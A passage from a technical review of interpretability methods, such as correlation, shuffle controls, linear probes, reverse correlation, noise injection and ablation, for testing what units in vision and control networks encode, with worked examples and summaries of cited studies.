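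Neither version detects a unit whose activation peaks in the middle of the variable's range, because the rise and the fall cancel. Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, but binning biases the estimate upwards. With ten bins for each variable and 1,000 samples, the estimate for unrelated variables is about 0.06 bits, so it also needs to be compared with estimates from shuffled data.

Neuroscientists often score bumps in a room with a related quantity, the spatial information content. Its usual formula is

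Σᵢ pᵢ (fᵢ / f̄) log₂(fᵢ / f̄),

where pᵢ is the share of time spent in part i of the room, fᵢ is the average activity there and f̄ is the overall average. A unit that is equally active throughout 1/32 of the room and silent elsewhere scores 5. In one typical setting of the networks in *Time Makes Space* (2024), about a tenth of the hidden units were active, and about 80 per cent of those scored above 5, while the inputs averaged 0.29. Since the formula uses only average activity, a high score doesn't mean that the unit responds the same way on every visit.

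Angles defeat plain correlation in a different way. Let θ be uniform from −180 to 180 degrees. A unit equal to cos θ has a correlation of exactly 0 with θ, because it takes the same value at θ and −θ. For a unit equal to sin θ, working in radians, the covariance with θ is 1 and the standard deviations are π/√3 and 1/√2, so

ρ = √6 / π ≈ 0.78.

The two units encode the angle equally well, and their scores differ only because of where the angle wraps around. If the experimenter writes the same angles on a scale from −90 to 270 degrees, the sine unit scores 0 and the cosine unit scores −0.78.

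The remedy is to regress the activation on both components,

r = b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ,

and report R². It is 1 for both units, wherever the range begins, and the two-argument arctangent of b₂ and b₁ gives the preferred angle. A rectified cosine unit, max(0, cos θ), reaches 0.84. Narrower bumps score lower still, unless the regression also includes cos 2θ, sin 2θ and higher multiples. For a plain bar without a dot, the regression should start with the doubled angle.

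### When two variables move together

A car that accelerates from rest gains speed and distance at the same time, so a unit that encodes one will also correlate with the other. Suppose position and velocity have a correlation of 0.6 in the recorded states, and a unit's activation is position plus independent noise, with a correlation of 0.9 with position. Its correlation with velocity is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which many researchers would report as velocity tuning.

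Partial correlation removes what a straight line in position explains from both the activation and the velocity, and then correlates the remainders:

ρ_rv·x = (ρ_rv − ρ_rx ρ_xv) / √((1 − ρ_rx²)(1 − ρ_xv²)).

Here the numerator is 0.54 − 0.54 = 0, so the unit does not encode velocity beyond what position explains. If the unit's correlation with velocity had been 0.70, the partial correlation would have been 0.46.

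The adjustment covers only the variables the experimenter measured, and only straight-line relationships. If activation and velocity both depend on the square of position, some of the shared curve survives and looks like a velocity code. A regression on several variables can include such terms. It can also include products:

r = b₀ + b₁x + b₂v + b₃xv.

The product is needed to detect units with multiplicative tuning. If position x and velocity v are independent and vary symmetrically around zero, a unit whose activation equals xv has zero correlation with each of them but correlates perfectly with their product.

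Independent sampling avoids this problem by making position and velocity uncorrelated. An experimenter can do this with a simulated ball by placing it anywhere at any speed, but it is seldom possible with a living animal. However, an independently sampled test set may contain combinations that never occurred in training, and units may behave differently on them. A recurrent network's activity also depends on earlier inputs, so the experimenter has to supply a sequence of inputs that leads to the desired state.

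### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that responded. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on a language model with random weights. It correlates the principal components of each layer's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each sentence was favourable. Several correlations pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, but according to the paper they probably wouldn't after a correction for the number of tests.

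With 300 independent samples, a correlation of about 0.11 passes that threshold, and about 50 of 1,000 unrelated units will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which raises the required correlation to about 0.23. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the units that pass.

Shuffling gives the same protection without assuming anything about the distribution of the activations. If b of B shuffles produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Twenty shuffles can therefore bring a single test below 0.05, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, but meeting a Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 units would take about 20,000. A method that needs fewer shuffles is to record the strongest correlation of any unit in each shuffle and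 accept only units whose real correlation exceeds 95 per cent of those maxima.

Recordings along a trajectory need a different shuffle. Successive frames of a moving robot are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames may hold far fewer independent observations. If the state and the activation each have a correlation of 0.99 from one frame to the next and otherwise drift at random, the usual approximation for the effective number of samples is

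n(1 − 0.99²)/(1 + 0.99²) ≈ 100.

Unrelated signals that drift slowly will often have a correlation of 0.2. Shuffling individual frames destroys the drift, which makes such a correlation look impossible by chance. A better control pairs the activity from one trajectory with the states from another, which keeps the drift in both. The held-out set should also consist of whole trajectories, because a random split of frames puts near-copies of the training data into the test set.

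Even a correlation that passes all these tests may not result from training, because the units of a random network also respond to changes in the picture. The relevant comparison is the same architecture with random weights, put through the same search for the best unit. This tests whether the network had to learn the relationship, which shuffled labels cannot do because they test only whether it could be an accident of sampling. In the random language model, for example, a probe on the layers also predicted sentiment in held-out sentences with better than chance accuracy. For claims about single units, the most relevant control is to rotate a trained layer's activity at random, since this changes only the axes.

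In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) tested networks on picture puzzles. The shade, number or size of some shapes increased steadily over five images, and the networks had to pick the next image from four options. Each network started with random weights and was trained only on the five images of its own puzzle, with ten small weight updates. It had three convolutional layers and five fully connected layers, ending in a single output unit. The networks chose correctly 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

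Barak and Loewenstein measured encoding by showing each network 120 images, 20 for each of six values of a feature, with the other features drawn at random. They then computed the absolute Pearson correlation between the feature and the activity of every fully connected unit. The average correlation with the feature relevant to the puzzle rose from layer to layer and with each update. Correlations with irrelevant features also rose, though less. Part of the average comes from taking absolute values, because with 120 images even a unit unrelated to the feature has an expected absolute correlation of about 0.07.

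These correlations come from layers that the ten updates had changed. The evidence about untrained units comes from accuracy. Freezing the convolutional layers at their random weights left it at 57 per cent, whereas removing them lowered it to 48 and freezing the fully connected layers lowered it to 34. Barak and Loewenstein conclude that random convolutional units already correlate with shade, number and size, and that the updates amplify whichever of them changes steadily along the sequence. That seems plausible for such simple features, since a unit that roughly adds up how much of the picture the shapes darken would correlate with all three without having learned to count.

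### From the best unit to the whole layer

A linear probe reverses the direction of the analysis and predicts the state variable from all the units at once. It chooses weights w and a constant c to minimise

Σᵢ(xᵢ − w·rᵢ − c)² + λ|w|²,

where rᵢ now lists the activations of the whole layer and the penalty λ discourages large weights. The score is R² on held-out states, which can be negative if the probe does worse than always guessing the mean.

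In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use sparse probes, which are limited to at most k units, to study the cases between one unit and the full layer. They apply the probes to yes-or-no properties of text, but note that the methods extend easily to continuous targets. With k = 1 and a continuous target, the fitted probe's R² is the square of the strongest Pearson correlation between any unit in the layer and the target.

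Choosing the units is hard because a layer of 1,000 units has about 166 million subsets of three. One approach ranks units individually, for example by their mutual information with the target, and keeps the top k. This can fail badly on a distributed code such as the earlier pair x + 10u and x − 10u, because neither unit scores high enough on its own to be selected. Gurnee and colleagues more often start with a larger probe, discard the units with the smallest weights, refit and repeat. For small k, they also use an algorithm that provably finds the best subset among the units that pass an initial screening.

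When the full probe scores higher than the best single unit, other units add information, but several different codes can produce this gap. The table lists R² for three simple layers. The angle's score is the average of the scores for its cosine and sine.

| Layer | Best unit | Best two units | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, each x plus independent noise of equal variance | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
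| Two units, x + 10u and x − 10u | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eight rectified cosine units for an angle, 45° apart | 0.42 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

In the first layer, every unit encodes x, and the full probe does better only because it averages out the noise. In the second, neither unit predicts x well alone. The third is an ordinary population code, and four of its units are enough to reach an R² of 1. How R² grows with k is therefore more informative than the gap between the single-unit and full-probe scores, and tuning curves are more informative still.

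Gurnee and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for text. If one unit predicts a property badly but several together predict it well, the property may share its units with unrelated properties, or it may be a union of narrower properties that each have a unit. They suggest checking which units are active together, because in a union only one unit responds to any given example. For state variables, units that respond in narrow bumps around different preferred values would show this pattern, whereas the two mixed units in the table would usually be active together.

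If there is no gap, one unit is enough to read the variable, but others may hold it too. Once a sparse probe has selected one good unit, adding its duplicates improves the fit little, so finding them requires removing the first unit and fitting again. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, a preprint that eLife published with reviews but without revision, did this on a large scale. It recorded how units in image-recognition networks responded to a simulated animal's view from 289 places in a virtual room, in 24 directions. Many units met the criteria that neuroscientists use for place, head-direction and border cells, including some in networks with random weights. Removing the units that best met the criteria and refitting the linear probes barely reduced the probes' accuracy, though removing the units with the largest probe weights reduced it more.

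That experiment removed units from the probe but left the network intact, so it does not test what the network uses. Comparison with an untrained baseline is also more important when a probe succeeds than when a single unit does, as the random network in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues illustrates.

### Tuning read from correlations between neurons

All these methods require knowing the state variable at the time of each recording. In *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, Lässig (2026) asks how much of a neuron's tuning can be recovered from the correlations between neurons alone, without the stimulus.

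Lässig used recordings of 12,894 neurons from the visual cortex of one mouse watching film clips. Lässig split the neurons into two halves, repeatedly drew samples of 512 from one half, and computed the correlation between the average responses of every pair in each sample. A transformer received the resulting 512 by 512 matrix and predicted cos 2θ and sin 2θ for each neuron's preferred orientation θ. Lässig trained it on neurons with known preferences in the first half and tested it on matrices made only of neurons from the second.

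The average error was 25 degrees. An uninformed guess is off by 45 degrees on average, because orientations repeat every 180 degrees, and always giving the single best answer is off by 41, because some orientations are more common. A linear readout of each neuron's own responses, which does use the timing of the film, had an error of 20 degrees. The matrix alone gave the same error when the responses came from a model fitted to the same recordings, which removes the noise between repeated showings. The transformer also predicted where on the screen each neuron responds, with an R² of 0.23 for the recorded responses and 0.48 for the model's.

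It is surprising that the matrix reveals absolute orientations at all. For idealised neurons with activity cos 2(θ − θᵢ) and a stimulus that covers all orientations evenly, the correlation between neurons i and j is

ρᵢⱼ = cos 2(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Neurons that prefer 0 and 30 degrees have a correlation of 0.5, and so do neurons that prefer 60 and 90 degrees. Rotating every preference by the same angle, or reflecting them all, leaves the correlation matrix unchanged, so it can show how the preferences are arranged relative to each other but not which neurons prefer 0 degrees.

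Real cortex departs from this symmetry. In the primary visual area, correlations among neurons that preferred orientations near 90 degrees were 1.77 times the average within the other orientation groups. Lässig simulated populations to test whether such a departure would be enough to recover absolute angles. Without it, the transformer recovered the arrangement but not the absolute angles. Adding a shared response among similarly tuned neurons, strongest at one orientation, let the transformer recover the absolute angles in all 15 runs. Making neurons that preferred orientations near horizontal and vertical more numerous or more sharply tuned rarely did.

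Lässig tried to remove the departure from the real data by subtracting an offset from each correlation according to the two neurons' true orientation groups, but the error did not rise. Subtracting the entire group structure should have made decoding impossible, yet it lowered the error from 20 to 17 degrees. Lässig discarded the result because the correction depended on the true labels and had put information about them into the matrix. The explanation for the absolute angles therefore rests on the simulations and on ruling out alternatives.

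The readout is also coarser than the average error suggests. In the recordings, the error was 19 degrees for neurons within 15 degrees of horizontal or vertical, but close to chance for neurons near the diagonals. The transformer correctly identified whether a neuron was nearer to horizontal or vertical in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for always choosing the more common orientation. The average error rose from 25 to 34 degrees when the test correlations came from different parts of the film than the training correlations.

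Transfer to other animals was weaker. In recordings from 33 more mice, the method could read orientation in unseen animals only from responses to moving gratings, and only when each sample mixed neurons from several mice. With samples from a single mouse, it did no better than a constant guess, within the uncertainty. The method also depends on labels, since the transformer learns from thousands of neurons whose tuning has already been measured against a stimulus. Lässig tested mouse neurons and simulated populations with built-in tuning, so it is still unknown whether correlations between units of a trained artificial network would reveal as much.

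## Measuring encoding with noise

Correlation and probes only observe a network. Noise probing adds random variation at one point and measures what changes elsewhere, so the experimenter knows what caused the change. The name covers several procedures, and what each can establish depends on where the noise goes:

| Where the noise goes | What the experimenter measures | What a clear effect establishes |
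|---|---|---|
| The input picture | Average noise, weighted by a unit's activation | Which pixels drive the unit |
| One state variable, with the others fixed | Variance of the unit's activation | The unit depends on that variable |
| Recorded activations, before fitting a probe | Loss of probe accuracy | Where the variable is readable |
| A unit's activation in the running network | Variance of the output | The network uses the unit |

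### Noise in the picture

Reverse correlation estimates what a neuron or unit responds to by averaging random inputs, weighted by the response to each. For a unit in the bar network, the steps are:

1. Choose a base picture x, such as uniform grey, and a noise variance s².
2. Add independent Gaussian noise n to every pixel and record the unit's activation r(x + n). Repeat with many noise pictures.
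3. Multiply each noise picture by the activation it produced, and average the products.
4. Divide by s². The result is a map with one weight per pixel.

The method works because of an identity for Gaussian noise:

E[n r(x + n)] = s² E[∇r(x + n)],

where the gradient ∇r lists the derivatives of the activation with respect to each pixel. The Gaussian density p satisfies n p(n) = −s²∇p(n), and integration by parts moves the derivative from p to r. The map is therefore the unit's average gradient over noisy versions of x. For a linear unit r = w·x + b, it equals the weights w. If the unit has a rectifier and no constant, and the base is grey (counted as zero), the map is w/2, because half of the noise pictures leave the unit silent.

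The map can be blank even for a unit that encodes the angle perfectly. When half of the bars are bright and half are dark, a unit that depends only on angle responds equally to a picture and its negative. If the same holds for noise pictures, n and −n cancel in the average. Adding the noise to a base picture that already contains a bar avoids this. For example, r = (w·x)² has the gradient 2(w·x)w, which averages to zero around grey but to 2(w·x₀)w around a base picture x₀. xcorr's *Reverse correlation* (2020), a post on a neuroscience blog, describes how Movshon and colleagues used this approach in 1978 to map cells with roughly quadratic responses by keeping a line in view.

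The measured weights also depend on the size of the noise. Suppose a unit computes x₁ + sin(10x₂) from two pixels. Noise around grey with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the pixels weights of 1 and 6.1, so the second appears to dominate. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the second weight is almost zero, because the noise averages over several cycles of the sine. Neuroscientists have often reported that a neuron's preferred stimulus changes with the type of stimulus they use, and xcorr points out that this could happen without adaptation, because the neuron is nonlinear.

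Reverse correlation also needs many samples. For a linear unit with equal weights on a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the error in each weight falls to a tenth of the weight only after about 78,000 noise pictures. Pairing each noise picture with its negative helps because it cancels the unit's constant activation. In an artificial network, one can instead compute the exact gradient for each noisy picture and average the gradients, which gives the same expected result, usually with less error. Reverse correlation remains useful when only a system's inputs and responses are accessible.

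In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2020) applied the method to whole classifiers as well as to units inside them. They gave a million pictures of noise to a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy, and averaged the pictures that the network assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. When they classified real digits by which average matched best, they were right 25.8 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, and using the average training image of each digit instead was right 63.1 per cent of the time.

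The results were much weaker for photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects. Averages from the best network classified 0.18 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing, and 564 of the classes received no noise pictures. Borji and Lin suggest that a million samples were too few. They also used noise pictures much smaller than the networks' training images.

They raised the accuracy for digits to 35.5 per cent with structured noise built from patterns fitted to the training digits. But if the noise has covariance C, the identity becomes E[n r(x + n)] = C E[∇r(x + n)], so the average also reflects the structure of the noise, which may explain some of the improvement. Multiplying the average by the inverse of C removes this effect and amounts to a least-squares regression of the activation on the noise.

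Random inputs that drift over time cause the same problem. In the training data of *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019), each step's angular velocity is 0.8 times the previous one plus fresh noise. If an experimenter averaged these velocities without correcting for this, a unit that follows only the current velocity would also appear to respond to the two previous steps, with relative weights of 0.8 and 0.64.

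Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2020), in *Probing machine-learning classifiers using noise, bubbles, and reverse correlation*, add noise to training examples, or generate noisy inputs if the training set is unavailable. They either add random values to the input or multiply it by a random mask that leaves only some patches, called bubbles, visible. From the classifier's responses, they identify which parts of the input most influence the decision and, separately, which features are most typical of each category. They demonstrated the method on a convolutional network that classifies written digits, and on other kinds of classifier that distinguish speech from music and identify sleep stages. In the bar network, such masks should show that hiding the dot makes 30 and 210 degrees indistinguishable, while hiding part of the bar has much less effect.

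### Labels that change with slight noise

Researchers can also add noise to the input to test how stable a description of a unit is. Some methods automatically label units in image networks with concepts such as "bed" or "bus". They find the image regions where a unit is most active and choose the concept that fits them best. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added Gaussian noise to the images used for labelling and reran two of these methods. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, for pixel values from 0 to 1, changed the labels of up to 28 per cent of units in the deeper layers. Deliberately designed changes to fewer than 10 per cent of the images altered the labels of more than 80 per cent of units.

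A unit's label can change even when its responses barely do, because the methods report only the best-scoring concept and two concepts may have nearly equal scores. Srivastava and colleagues also compared the wording of descriptions before and after adding noise, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical text. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, similarity averaged 0.84 in an early layer and 0.74 in a late one, so many of the new descriptions may have resembled the old ones.

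State variables can cause the same problem. If a unit has a correlation of 0.61 with speed and 0.60 with distance, calling it a speed unit hides how close the scores are, and a different sample of pictures might reverse their order. Publishing the scores for every candidate variable avoids this.

### Noise in one state variable

A simulator or a drawing program allows an experimenter to vary the state variable itself:

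1. Draw a complete state at random, such as a bar's angle, contrast, thickness and background.
2. Hold everything fixed except the angle, and draw many new values for it.
3. Render each picture, record the unit's activation and compute the variance.
4. Repeat from other starting states and average the variances.

Write x for the chosen variable and o for all the others. The unit's sensitivity to x is

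Sₓ = E_o[Varₓ r(x, o)],

where the inner variance comes from changing x while o stays fixed. If the new values differ from the starting value only by small noise of variance s², this is approximately s² E[(∂r/∂x)²]. To compare variables measured in different units, such as degrees and metres, the experimenter can make each variable's noise the same fraction of its normal spread.

Adding noise to one variable at a time separates the effects of correlated variables. If a unit follows only position, changing velocity alone leaves its activation unchanged, so its sensitivity to velocity is zero even if position and velocity are strongly correlated in the recorded data.

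The measure also detects the product unit r = xv, which correlation with x or v alone misses. Let x and v be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Varying x with v fixed produces a variance of v², which averages to 1, so Sₓ = 1. By symmetry, S_v = 1. The unit's total variance is also 1, so the two sensitivities add up to more than the total. This happens whenever variables interact, because the interaction's variance counts towards both.

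Drawing the other variables at random, as Barak and Loewenstein did in their picture puzzles, also breaks the links between the variables. But the other variables still affect the unit, which adds scatter and lowers the correlation. Holding them fixed removes the scatter as well.

*Visualizing and Understanding Vision System* (2020) describes an experiment of this kind on a network that reconstructs images of digits. The researchers moved digits horizontally in 128 trials and recorded a layer of 32 units. Five units correlated with horizontal position at the 1 per cent level, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. The layer's activity predicted horizontal and vertical position most accurately, size less accurately and orientation least accurately. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the training digits, which already varied in size and orientation.

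Sometimes an experimenter can't vary one quantity while holding all the others fixed. If a network receives positions x₁ and x₂ from two successive frames, velocity is their difference, so changing it means moving at least one of them. Suppose a unit simply copies x₁. If the experimenter varies the velocity while holding x₂ fixed, x₁ has to move, and the unit appears to encode velocity. Holding x₁ fixed instead gives a sensitivity of zero. Running both versions distinguishes units that follow only one position from a unit that computes x₂ − x₁, which is sensitive to velocity in both.

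### Noise in recorded activity

Adding noise to stored activations before fitting a probe shows where a variable is readable. Klubička and Kelleher (2022) used this method in *Probing with Noise* to test whether information lies in the direction of an activity vector or in its length. They studied sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors from either GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, or BERT, whose word vectors depend on the surrounding sentence.

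To destroy the direction, they replaced each vector with a random one of the same length. To destroy the length, they rescaled each vector to a random length and kept its direction. After each change they trained a new probe, a small nonlinear network. They repeated this 50 times to obtain confidence intervals and compared the results with probes trained on random vectors. One of their ten tasks was to predict the number of words in a sentence, sorted into six bins. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

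| Vectors given to the probe | GloVe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.948 | 0.973 |
| Random length | 0.938 | 0.973 |
| Random direction | 0.548 | 0.505 |
| Both random | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Most of the information is in the direction, since randomising it brings the score close to chance. In GloVe, the length alone still gives 0.548, and this small advantage over chance disappears when the length is randomised too. Klubička and Kelleher rely on this comparison because randomising the length slightly lowered nearly all of GloVe's scores, which they suspect is a side effect of the procedure. The length of a GloVe vector also correlated with the sentence-length bins, at −0.73 by one measure of vector length and −0.38 by another, so longer sentences tended to have shorter vectors. Citing earlier work, they give the plausible reason that averaging more word vectors cancels more of their variation.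 If so, this encoding of sentence length comes from the averaging and not from anything the system learned.

A vector's length depends on all its units, so in this case a probe can read a quantity that no single unit carries alone. One could also replace a single unit's recorded activation with noise, but the refitted probe would read the variable from any other units that carry it. Neither version tests what the network uses, because the network never runs with the altered activity. The same limitation applies when researchers remove units from a probe.

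### Noise in the running network

High correlations don't show that a network uses a variable either. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) finds weighted sums of a navigating agent's network activity and of its behaviour that correlate as strongly as possible. The first five to ten pairs had correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 or more, but the paper acknowledges that this does not prove that the activity drives the agent's decisions.

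A direct test is to add noise to a unit while the network runs and see whether the output changes. If the noise has variance s² and the output is y, then to first order

Var(y) ≈ s²(∂y/∂r)².

The derivative includes every path from the unit to the output. The derivative depends on the input, so the experimenter should average the variance over many pictures.

Suppose two units both equal the angle, r₁ = r₂ = θ, but the output reads only the first, so y = r₁. Each unit has a correlation of 1 with the angle. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the first unit changes the output by the same amount, while adding it to the second has no effect. Adding noise to the picture could not reveal this difference, because both units compute the same function of the picture.

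A unit that encodes contrast rather than the angle would also pass noise to the output if the network used contrast to compute the angle, so the noise test alone does not show what a unit encodes. It has to be combined with a tuning curve or a sensitivity measurement.

A small effect is also ambiguous. Suppose 100 units all equal θ, and the output is their average. Each unit has a derivative of 1/100. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the output by:

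- 0.001 if it enters one unit;
- 0.01 if it enters all units independently, because independent noise partly cancels;
- 0.1 if all units receive the same noise.

Testing one unit at a time would suggest that the angle hardly matters, although the output depends entirely on it.

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add independent Gaussian noise to every unit in every layer of an image classifier, run each image many times and count the predicted classes. They define an image's escape noise as the smallest noise level at which the classifier predicts its original class in no more than half of the runs. A typical picture of a horse kept its class at a standard deviation of 0.2, while an unusual one changed to "bird" or "airplane" at lower levels. The average escape noise fell as the share of randomly labelled training images rose.

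Ren and colleagues also show that noise in the image is a restricted form of noise in the activity. To first order, image noise can shift a layer's activity only in directions that the earlier layers produce from small pixel changes, while noise added to the units can shift it in any direction. However, APEX disturbs all the units at once, so it measures how stable a prediction is and cannot identify which units encode a variable.

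That freedom has a drawback, because noise can push activity outside the range that later layers received in training. If two units carry cos θ and sin θ, their activity lies on a circle, but independent noise moves it off the circle to points that correspond to no angle. Ren and colleagues prove that, for any fixed draw of the noise, the predicted class eventually stops depending on the image as the noise grows. With noise this strong, networks that an attacker had trained to output a target class whenever a trigger was present mostly predicted that class even without the trigger. This can help detect tampering, but it is weak evidence of how the network processes ordinary images.

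Scaling the noise to each unit's normal variance makes unrealistic activations less likely. Alternatively, a unit's activation can be replaced with its activation for a different picture. Each value is then realistic, though its combination with the activations of other units may not be.

### Recurrent networks that prefer noise

Testing a network without noise is not always a neutral baseline, because removing the noise can worsen performance. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, trained recurrent networks with random noise in every unit and tested them at different noise levels. The tasks included calculating a sine, steering a particle through a maze and tracking position from speed and heading. When the noise was added before the activation function, networks trained with enough of it performed best with noise, often at about the training level. In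 position tracking, the best level was generally lower than the training level. When the noise was added after the activation function, networks performed best without it.

The difference comes from the average activity. If a rectified unit's total input is zero, its activation without noise is zero. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added before the rectifier, the rectifier sets the negative half to zero and passes the positive half, so the average activation is 0.2. The rest of the network adapts to that average during training, so removing the noise shifts the output. The effect is largest near the threshold. With an input of 1, the same noise raises the average by only 0.004. Training also favours operating near the threshold, because the rectifier suppresses part of the noise there. Noise added after the rectifier averages to zero and causes no shift.

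Eckstein and Srinivasan found that errors away from the preferred level came mainly from such systematic shifts rather than greater scatter. The first-order formula covers only the scatter, so an experimenter should also record how the average output changes. If a network was trained with noise, tuning curves measured without it may also be shifted. Keeping the training noise and averaging over repeated runs is safer.

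### Selective units that networks can lose

Ablation replaces random noise with a fixed change, usually by setting a unit's activation to zero. One might expect the units most closely tuned to a category to matter most, but experiments on image classifiers have mostly found otherwise. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's selectivity for a class as

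(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. They then removed each unit and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

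In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed groups of units from four networks trained on 1,000 kinds of objects. They divided the units in each layer into 16 equal groups by selectivity for a class and average activation. Removing a group caused the most damage when its units were both highly selective and highly active. Linear probes could also identify the class well from units that responded less to it than to other classes, but removing those units did not affect the networks' recognition of it.

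Part of this pattern probably comes from the method. Setting a unit's activation r to zero changes the output y by about −r ∂y/∂r, so it has little effect on a unit that is already near zero, even if later layers depend on that unit heavily. Zero can also be a meaningful value. If a unit encodes a bar's angle as θ/360, setting it to zero gives later layers an angle of 0 degrees. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its average damaged performance more than setting it to zero.

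Redundancy is another explanation for the small effects. In the example with 100 identical units, each is perfectly tuned, but removing one lowers the output by only 1 per cent. Training can encourage such copies. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so Morcos and colleagues reasoned that copying information to several units could protect a network. Their networks lost little training accuracy until the researchers had removed about the same share of units as dropout had during training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in networks trained on random labels than in those trained on correct ones.

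Control networks can also keep working after losing many units. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (*How Do You Act?*, 2020) trained networks to balance a pole on a cart and to swing up a pole or pendulum. In the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer's 400 units generally had no effect, but removing 30 per cent of the second layer almost always caused severe damage. They suggest that the first layer's units were either redundant or never needed. In the task of swinging up the pole on the cart, they also measured how strongly each unit's activity correlated with the network's actions. Removing one block of 20 units made these correlations stronger overall, yet the network failed the task.

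This evidence applies only indirectly to units that encode angles or speeds, because the experiments on image classifiers measured selectivity for classes. Morcos and colleagues suggest that their results may extend to selectivity for features, which they did not examine. Hayne and colleagues note that selectivity for low-level features can play a different role in a network. Small effects should also be easier to detect in regression tasks, because a network that outputs an angle can show a change of 1 per cent, while a classifier's answer changes only when another class scores higher.

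An experimenter can distinguish an unused unit from one of many copies by finding all the units that carry the variable and adding the same noise to each. In the example with 100 copies, this shared noise moves the output 100 times as much as noise in one unit. If the output still doesn't move, the network isn't using that group for the inputs tested, though it may be using other copies that the search missed.

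## Orientation and pose in image networks

No published study appears to have trained a small convolutional network to report an object's orientation and then tested its units by both correlation and noise. The available evidence comes from related studies, mostly from 2016 to 2024, that each cover part of that experiment. Some trained networks to output a position or a pose, while others looked for orientation tuning in networks trained only to classify pictures.

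### Output units with a chosen code

In *Advantages of Neural Population Coding for Deep Learning*, Hoffmann (2024) trained small networks without convolutional layers to locate a single lit pixel in a row of 20. The target output for pixel i was i/20. Hoffmann then raised the value of a randomly chosen pixel by an amount a and counted a failure whenever the network's output was off by more than 1.5 pixels.

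A single layer with one output unit learns the weights

wᵢ = i/20 − b,

where b is the unit's constant. On clean inputs, the unit's correlation with position is exactly 1, and reverse correlation would return this ramp of weights. The ramp also makes the unit fragile. If b is 0.5, pixel 19 has a weight of 0.45, so raising it by 0.2 shifts the output by 0.09, or 1.8 pixels. Hoffmann's formula for the failure rate, 1 − 3/(20a), gives 25 per cent at a = 0.2 and 70 per cent at a = 0.5.

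The alternative is a population code of 20 output units with Gaussian tuning, in which the most active unit gives the answer. A stray pixel adds a second, smaller bump of activity, and the theory predicts no failures until *a* reaches about 0.835.

Hoffmann also tested one-hot outputs, where the target is 1 for the correct unit and 0 for all others. In simulations, these were slightly more robust than the population code in networks with one or three layers, but the population code was the most robust with five or eight. A likely reason is that the one-hot loss keeps falling as the values before the output function become more extreme. In the eight-layer networks, these values were about five times as large with one-hot outputs as with the population code, so a disturbance could more easily override the correct answer.

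Hoffmann then trained convolutional networks to report the three-dimensional orientation of objects from T-LESS, a collection of plain industrial parts, many of them symmetric. The population code had a unit for every combination of 2,562 rotation axes and 36 angles, with a tuning width of 20 degrees. The "single-variable" networks output the orientation directly as six numbers, the first two columns of the rotation matrix. The table gives one of three accuracy scores, in per cent, based on the largest distance between the object's surface in the predicted and true poses, allowing for symmetry. The methods rank in the same order on the other two scores.

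| Output | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Population code | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| One-hot | 63.7 | 63.8 |
| Direct coordinates | 23.7 | 22.9 |
| Random weights | 9.0 | 1.7 |

Symmetry explains part of the gap. A plain bar looks the same at 30 and 210 degrees, so two identical pictures can have different correct labels. If the network outputs (cos θ, sin θ), the answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two labels, (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any angle. A population code can have a peak at each angle, and Hoffmann's targets had one for every equivalent pose.

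To give the direct coordinates a better chance, Hoffmann compared the predictions for object 5 with the nearest equivalent pose. This removes the averaging, but the output still has to jump somewhere, because a plain bar looks the same after half a turn, while a direction that follows it smoothly is reversed.

Symmetry may not be the whole explanation. Object 4 looks the same however far it turns about its own axis, so Hoffmann had the direct network output only the three coordinates of an axis. That should have removed the ambiguity, yet the network still scored 23.7 per cent. The comparison also omits targets adjusted for symmetry, such as the doubled angle for a plain bar, and these might have done much better.

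These results are about which output format works best. They provide little evidence about the codes that networks develop without being trained to produce them, since the output units have Gaussian tuning only because Hoffmann made it the target.

### Mirror-symmetric tuning in a face network

Hidden layers are more informative. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) used a program that draws a face from numbers for its shape, texture, lighting and pose. They trained a network to recover those numbers from the picture. The network's last convolutional layer, f3, is followed by one fully connected hidden layer, f4, and then the output layer, f5.

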